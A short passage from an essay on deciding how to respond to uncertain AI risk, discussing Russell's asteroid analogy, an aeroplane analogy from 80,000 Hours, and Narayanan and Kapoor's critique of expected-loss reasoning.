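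Timing also matters, because preparation that starts late usually prevents less. Russell gives the example of an asteroid that astronomers expect to hit the Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on deflecting it, because nobody knows how long that would take. Even a correct prediction that a danger is thirty years away may therefore give no reason to delay preparation.

80,000 Hours compares the disagreement over AI to a disagreement over an aeroplane that 30% of experts say will explode. The lack of a consensus would be a poor reason to board. The comparison works because a passenger can easily take another flight. Stopping AI development would require far greater sacrifices, so justifying it would take a higher probability of disaster, or at least a better-supported one, than justifying funding for safety research.

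The formula can also justify almost anything if the loss is large enough. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that people who count every life that might ever exist can make $L$ so large that any invented probability exceeds the threshold. They prefer policies that would be worth having even if the risk turned out to be negligible. That is a good rule for expensive or coercive measures, but it is too strict for cheap ones, especially experiments that could change the probability estimate, as counting neutrons changed Fermi's 10%.
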